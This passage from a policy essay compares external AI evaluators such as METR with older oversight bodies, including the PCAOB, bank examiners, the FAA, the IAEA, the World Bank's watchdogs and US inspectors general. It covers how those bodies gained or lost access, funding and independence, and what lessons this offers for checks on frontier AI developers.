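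Evaluators could show how good their judgement is by making predictions. METR advised Anthropic in 2025 to predict its models' performance so that surprises would be easier to see. An evaluator could similarly estimate, before a release, the chance of specific events over the next six months, such as an outsider breaking a certain safeguard. If it gave 40 such events a 5% chance each, about two should happen. If ten did, it would have greatly underestimated the risk. Disasters are too rare to score this way, so accurate predictions of smaller failures would be only indirect evidence of good judgement about the largest risks.

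Tracing an evaluator's influence would require a record of what the developer planned to do before it saw the evaluator's report. The developer could write down its planned release date, safeguards and limits on internal use, and give a sealed copy to someone outside the company. After reading the report, it would record any changes and its reasons for them. Suppose a developer changed its plans after 12 of 20 critical reports, but also after 11 of 20 favourable ones. The evaluators would probably be making little difference, since the plans changed about as often after either kind of report. If the developer changed its plans after only two of the favourable reports, many more of the changes that followed critical reports could be attributed to the evaluators.

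## How other powerful institutions have treated external checks

Accountants, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have argued for decades with the institutions they check about access, payment and publication. The table compares six older kinds of institution with frontier AI developers on the same six questions. It describes the usual arrangement, using American rules for companies, banks and aircraft makers. The last column gives one well-known response for each, which may make the record look worse than it is, because institutions that quietly accept criticism rarely get attention for it.

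| Institution | Who appoints the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner may see | Who publishes | What obstruction costs | A response to unwelcome findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Independent directors | The company | All financial records | The company, with the auditor's signed opinion | Up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation | Enron complained about a critical auditor, whose firm moved him |
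| Large banks | Federal regulators | Mostly the banks, through fees | Books, records and staff | Usually nobody, since results are confidential | Up to five years in prison | Silicon Valley Bank left dozens of findings unresolved |
| Aircraft makers | The aviation regulator, which lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks | Taxpayers, and the manufacturer for its own employees | Designs and test results | The regulator, though much of the evidence stays private | Fines, prosecution or loss of delegated powers | Boeing defended the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it |
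| States under nuclear inspection | An international agency, though a state may refuse individual inspectors | The agency's member states | Declared material and sites, and more if the state agrees | The agency, mainly to its member states | Referral to the UN Security Council | North Korea left the treaty |
| World Bank Group | The group's boards | The group | Project files, staff and affected communities | The watchdog, after the board has considered its report | No fixed penalty | A board rejected its watchdog's findings |
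| US federal agencies | The president, with the Senate's consent at larger agencies | Taxpayers | All agency records, by law | The inspector general | A report to Congress | The president dismissed inspectors |
| Frontier AI developers | Usually the developer | The developer, donors or governments | What the developer agrees to show | Usually the evaluator, subject to redaction or approval | Bad publicity, unless a law such as the EU's AI Act applies | Anthropic allowed METR to publish its criticism and invited it back |

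### Listed companies: Enron and the auditors' regulator

Enron, an energy company, hid much of its debt in partnerships that its own executives had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from consulting and other work. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

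Employees of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents as the government began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstruction. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Until 2002, American accounting firms policed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and found them sound, which is a warning to AI evaluators who plan to certify one another. Congress ended that system with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The company still pays its auditor, but independent directors rather than managers now hire it. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must change every five years.

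The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and punishes bad work. Its inspectors review the 50 to 60 riskiest audits a year at each of the four biggest firms, according to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within a year. AI developers could accept a similar rule that makes a redacted weakness public if they don't fix it by a deadline.

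Some evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections improve audits. For years China and several other countries barred the PCAOB from inspecting their audit firms, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't, and reported in 2016 that the auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail or had weak controls. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors stayed shut out, and by December 2022 the PCAOB said it had full access.

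Inspectors can also be tempted to help the firms they inspect. KPMG hired an employee of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies, and he brought confidential information with him. Others at the PCAOB leaked which of KPMG's audits it was going to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Efforts to weaken the PCAOB

In May 2025, 23 years after Enron's collapse, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have ended funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and oversees the PCAOB. The Senate's rules adviser decided that the plan didn't belong in a budget bill, which meant it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate (Bramwell 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the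 Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*).

The SEC could change the PCAOB without Congress. SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked PCAOB chair Erica Williams to resign in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC replaced four of the five board members and named Jim Logothetis chair. He had retired from EY, one of the four biggest firms the PCAOB inspects. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* predicted gentler inspections of audit firms and fewer enforcement actions against them.

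In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), Atkins said that the PCAOB has considerable authority over audit firms and that the SEC must stop it from burdening them excessively. He approved a budget that was 9.4% smaller and cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52%. Some accountants had complained that the PCAOB made too much of minor mistakes under Williams, who imposed record fines. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant at the SEC, replied that the inspectors had found serious problems that the firms were trying to play down. The budget cut doesn't settle who was right, because an examiner can be too strict and still be right about the serious problems.

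The PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, similar to the levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* that the fee fell by 18.4% for 2026. A compulsory levy stops the examined companies from withholding the money, but the body that approves the levy can still reduce it.

In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control, and on 2 November the SEC approved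 changes to the rule his plan depends on (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Inspecting the system might reveal why a firm repeats a mistake. But Deloitte judged Andersen's system sound after a review that did not cover the Enron audit.

### Banks: the examiners Anthropic compares itself to

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have often missed dangers at the banks where they worked.

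In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by a London office. About 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, were working at the bank at the time. A Senate subcommittee found that the London office had broken its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and that the bank had left important figures out of its reports to the regulator. The examiners had not followed up on the warnings they did receive. JPMorgan later paid regulators $920 million.

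Other examiners have described pressure to go easy on banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong. In 2009 he reported that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, said it fired her the next year because she wouldn't soften a finding about Goldman's conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her suit without a trial. But her secret recordings of meetings, which journalists broadcast in 2014, showed supervisors reluctant to confront Goldman.

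Examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems. Examiners who don't use their legal power may have no more effect than AI evaluators who have none.

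Anthropic has copied the banking practice of placing outside examiners inside the company more than it has copied the examiners' powers. METR can't order changes, as a bank examiner can, but it can tell the public what is wrong, which bank examiners usually can't. Secrecy is easier to justify in banking, because a public warning may start a run on deposits that destroys the bank. A warning about an AI model could help an attacker, but it wouldn't usually cause the failure it describes. AI evaluators therefore have a stronger case for publishing than bank examiners do. They also have a greater need to publish, because publication is their only sanction.

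Jacob Krell, a security specialist, doubts that six people can audit Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with bank examiners "works against them". Bank regulators use whole teams of resident examiners, rotate them, and follow a process refined over decades.

### Aircraft: Boeing's employees as certifiers

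The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. It once appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a system it adopted in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

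Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but many of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. The pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later.

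A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes published a 2016 internal Boeing survey. In it, 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. They had more access than AI evaluators have, and much of the necessary expertise, but they worked for the company whose schedule their objections would delay.

Congress tightened the rules for delegating safety work to manufacturers in 2020, partly by giving the FAA a say in who does it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA. By then the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began letting the company issue them again every other week. That November, a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request. Delegation survived because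 the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate checks to developers, since developers employ most of the people who understand their models.

### States: inspectors who need consent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons accepts inspections when it joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the state is sovereign and can leave the treaty, its position is more like that of an AI developer under a voluntary agreement than that of a bank.

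Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material and facilities that states had declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, but each state chooses whether to sign it. An AI auditor who works from a developer's own list of its models could likewise miss any that the developer left out.

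In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples that contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, withdrew from the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which then could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

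North Korea first threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to a request for access, so other governments could at least tell that something was wrong. The treaty strengthens that signal by requiring a country to give three months' notice and state its reasons before it leaves. An AI developer that doesn't renew an evaluator's contract sends a much weaker signal. Developers could promise to give notice and publish their reasons before they end an evaluator's access.

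### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

Like the AI developers, the World Bank believes its work helps people, including those who object to its projects. It is a lender owned by governments, and its stated purpose is "a world free of poverty on a livable planet".

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to help pay for a dam on India's Narmada river that would flood the homes of many thousands of people. After years of protest, it commissioned an independent review, which concluded in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own resettlement policies. The Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), by a campaigner who wrote his doctorate on the panel, calls the panel "a political concession" won by the communities the Bank's projects had harmed.

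The World Bank's Inspection Panel acts on complaints from people affected by a project. It asks management to respond, then advises the board on whether to investigate. If the board agrees, the panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies, and the board decides how to respond to the findings. The panel can't award compensation or stop a loan. But it accepts complaints before the board has approved a project, as Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* notes, so people can object while the design can still change.

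The World Bank's Inspection Panel had an effect from its first case, which concerned a dam in Nepal. The Bank withdrew from that project in 1995. But managers soon learned to offer the board a plan to fix the problems before it had decided whether to investigate, which made an investigation look unnecessary. The board stopped this in 1999. In 2008 the panel reported that Bank staff had given it misleading information about a project in Albania, and the Bank's president called the Bank's record there "appalling".

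The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private investment arm, got its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), in 1999. The CAO judges whether the IFC followed its own policies, much as an Illinois auditor will judge whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

### The Cambodian loans

In 2022 the CAO began to examine complaints about six IFC-financed Cambodian lenders that made small loans to farmers and traders. The IFC's managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023 by arguing that the subject was outside the CAO's mandate, then dropped the objection, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The CAO sent the board a 142-page report in October 2025. ICIJ had also seen an earlier draft that described the lenders'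 conduct in far more detail.

The CAO found that the IFC had not done proper checks before investing more than $400 million in Cambodian microfinance. Lenders had pressed people to repay by selling their land or taking their children out of school. Some families were told to sell their children, according to The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog’s findings* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) adds that, in the CAO's view, the IFC broke its own sustainability policy by failing to protect poor borrowers and Indigenous peoples' land.

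Managers at the International Finance Corporation (IFC) answered that the policies cited by its Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) did not apply to microfinance. On 24 June 2026 the board sided with the managers. It said there had been "no policy noncompliance" but approved a plan to help the 18 people who had complained, for example by rescheduling their loans (IFC, 2026). Janine Ferretti, who led the CAO, resigned the next day. *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026) gives no reason except that she had decided "in the wake of the Board's decision" and after careful reflection.

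The board then ordered the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones until it had discussed the policy (CAO (2026)). ICIJ counted 11 suspended cases, ten of them in Cambodia.

Campaigners called the board's decision unprecedented. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) said that by finding no breach, the board had freed management from having to draw up a plan to repair the harm its investments had done. There was a partial precedent in 2013, when the IFC's managers disputed many of the CAO's findings about a coal plant in western India and the World Bank's president accepted their response. But the CAO reported to the president then. It has since reported to the boards, a change meant to protect its independence from management, and in 2026 the board itself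 rejected its findings.

The board has a plausible argument that a policy written for dams and factories fits badly with small loans, and it has promised to consider whether the next version should cover them. Its timing is harder to defend. Management had raised the question of mandate three years earlier, and the board could have settled it before the CAO spent two years investigating. Because the board ruled only after reading the findings, outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the CAO's reading of the policy or to the findings themselves. An AI developer could avoid that suspicion by settling any dispute about scope before an evaluator starts.

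### The merger of the Bank's watchdogs

Two weeks before it rejected the report, the IFC's board and the group's other boards had voted to merge the CAO, the Inspection Panel and a dispute-resolution office. The World Bank (2026) said the new Independent Accountability Mechanism would report directly to the boards, its rules would be no weaker than the old ones, and the merger would not affect active cases. The suspensions came four weeks later and had a different cause, but they made the promise about active cases less useful to the people whose cases had stopped.

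The boards approved merging the three complaint offices before anyone had written the new rules, and published the task force's final report only after they had voted. Critics therefore could not compare the drafts in time to object. A merger can be sensible, since three offices with different rules confuse people in remote villages, and the Bank Information Center had itself supported modernising the system.

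Control over the choice of leader also shifted to some extent. Civil society representatives had sat for many years on the committee that chose the CAO's head, according to Eurodad's open letter *CSOs call on the World Bank Group*. The more than 50 organisations that signed it asked the boards to keep that practice. On 4 November the boards appointed Um Woo-chong, a former senior official of the Asian Development Bank, who takes office on 18 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026)). He has spent most of his career inside a development bank, so he knows how such banks work, but that background can also raise doubts about his independence. The same is true of AI evaluators who used to work for developers.

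### US inspectors general

Congress created a dozen inspectors general in 1978, after a fraud scandal at the agency that manages the government's buildings and supplies. Each works inside a federal agency, looks for waste and abuse, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Their reports are usually public. Inspectors general have offices, staff and a legal right to their agency's records, which makes them the closest match to evaluators who work inside an AI developer with legal backing.

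Agencies have disputed what an inspector general's right to "all" records covers. The FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general for years, citing secrecy laws, until Congress passed a law in 2016 confirming that the right had no such exceptions. A contract that gives an AI evaluator access to "relevant" documents leaves much more room for such disputes.

A US president may dismiss an inspector general, and Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired several. Since 2022 the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Donald Trump did neither when he removed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. ProPublica journalists Lerner and Rutledge put the total for the year at more than 18 and wrote that he had replaced several with political loyalists.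 In February 2025 he dismissed the inspector general of USAID, the American aid agency, the day after that office criticised the effects of his cuts to aid.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could follow the legal procedure and dismiss them again after 30 days. The law made lawful dismissals slower and more embarrassing, but it gave the inspectors little protection once the president ignored it. If an AI law lets someone remove an auditor, it should say what happens to the auditor's work when the removal is unlawful. For instance, it could keep the auditor in place until a court rules.

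That October the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the inspectors general, and some of their websites went offline. The office released part of the money the following month.

### Scandals, budgets and mandates

Most of these checks followed a scandal. Sarbanes-Oxley followed Enron, the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and the Inspection Panel followed the Narmada protests. The AI developers' pledges of September 2026 fit the pattern, since they came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, although Amodei had other reasons for proposing embedded evaluators. Institutions accept a check when the public has just seen what happens without one. That is also the best time to write protections into law, because support fades. By the time opponents nearly abolished the PCAOB, few members of Congress had been in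 office during the Enron scandal.

Institutions rarely refuse outside checks openly. Only the states in these cases expelled their examiners, and even Iran called its decision a suspension. In the other cases, those in charge changed the examiner's budget or leadership, or narrowed its mandate. Audit firms objected that the PCAOB under Williams would "fundamentally alter the role of auditors" by giving them a heavier duty to detect fraud, and the IFC's managers objected that microfinance was outside the CAO's remit. Such arguments are more useful to an institution than a plain refusal because they are sometimes right. AI evaluators should therefore watch for changes in scope at least as closely as for redactions.

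### Whether a public mission helps

Mission-driven institutions do some things that companies don't. The World Bank lets people harmed by a project start an investigation. No bank examiner or company auditor offers this, and neither does any agreement between AI developers and evaluators. Someone harmed by a chatbot can complain to the developer but can't make METR investigate. The Bank also publishes damaging reports about itself, though the IFC's board held back one about a rubber company in Liberia for over a year.

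A mission also gives an institution reasons to overrule its critics. When the IFC's board rejected the CAO's findings, it cited the 1.3 billion adults worldwide without a bank account and the 1.7 million farmers reached by the IFC's Cambodian clients. Those figures may be correct, but they don't show whether the IFC had checked its lenders properly. A developer convinced that its models will cure diseases could use the same reasoning to reject a warning that would delay a model.

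The comparison can't isolate the effect of having a mission, because the World Bank and the federal agencies, which have missions, also lack a strong outside authority over them. The Bank has broad legal immunity. In 2019, in a case about the Indian coal plant, the Supreme Court ruled that the IFC's immunity wasn't absolute, but the villagers who sued still lost in the lower courts. Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026) says the Bank's defenders point to its watchdogs when asked to justify its immunity. JPMorgan and Boeing, by contrast, had to pay large penalties to authorities they didn't control.

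OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Boeing in that states and customers can sue them. But OpenAI's system for disputes with evaluators is closer to the IFC's, because its own Safety and Security Committee makes the final decision. The IFC's board also made the final decision, and it sided with management. This evidence suggests that a public mission makes an institution more willing to set up a watchdog but no more willing to obey it.

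### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI evaluators have no standard measure of whether a model would deceive its developers, whereas accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. In this respect, evaluators most resemble the CAO, which had to interpret a general policy and lost when the institution preferred another interpretation. Until standards exist, a developer can dismiss almost any unwelcome finding as a matter of opinion. NPR found evaluators already dealing with a "lopsided power dynamic".

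AI also changes faster than anything these examiners look at. Accountants audit a financial year after it ends, and the FAA spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX, which airlines will fly for decades. An AI developer may replace a model before an evaluator finishes writing about it. Annual audits and two-year investigations like the CAO's would be too slow for AI, so the older institutions are poor guides to timing.

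The most practical difference is that AI has fewer qualified outside examiners. Even after cuts, the PCAOB had a budget of $362 million for 2026, while METR's donors had committed about $71 million in the six months to August. In 2012, a single regulator had 65 resident examiners at JPMorgan, more than ten times as many as METR has at Anthropic. Those examiners still missed a $6 billion loss, even though banking had settled rules and penalties for obstruction.
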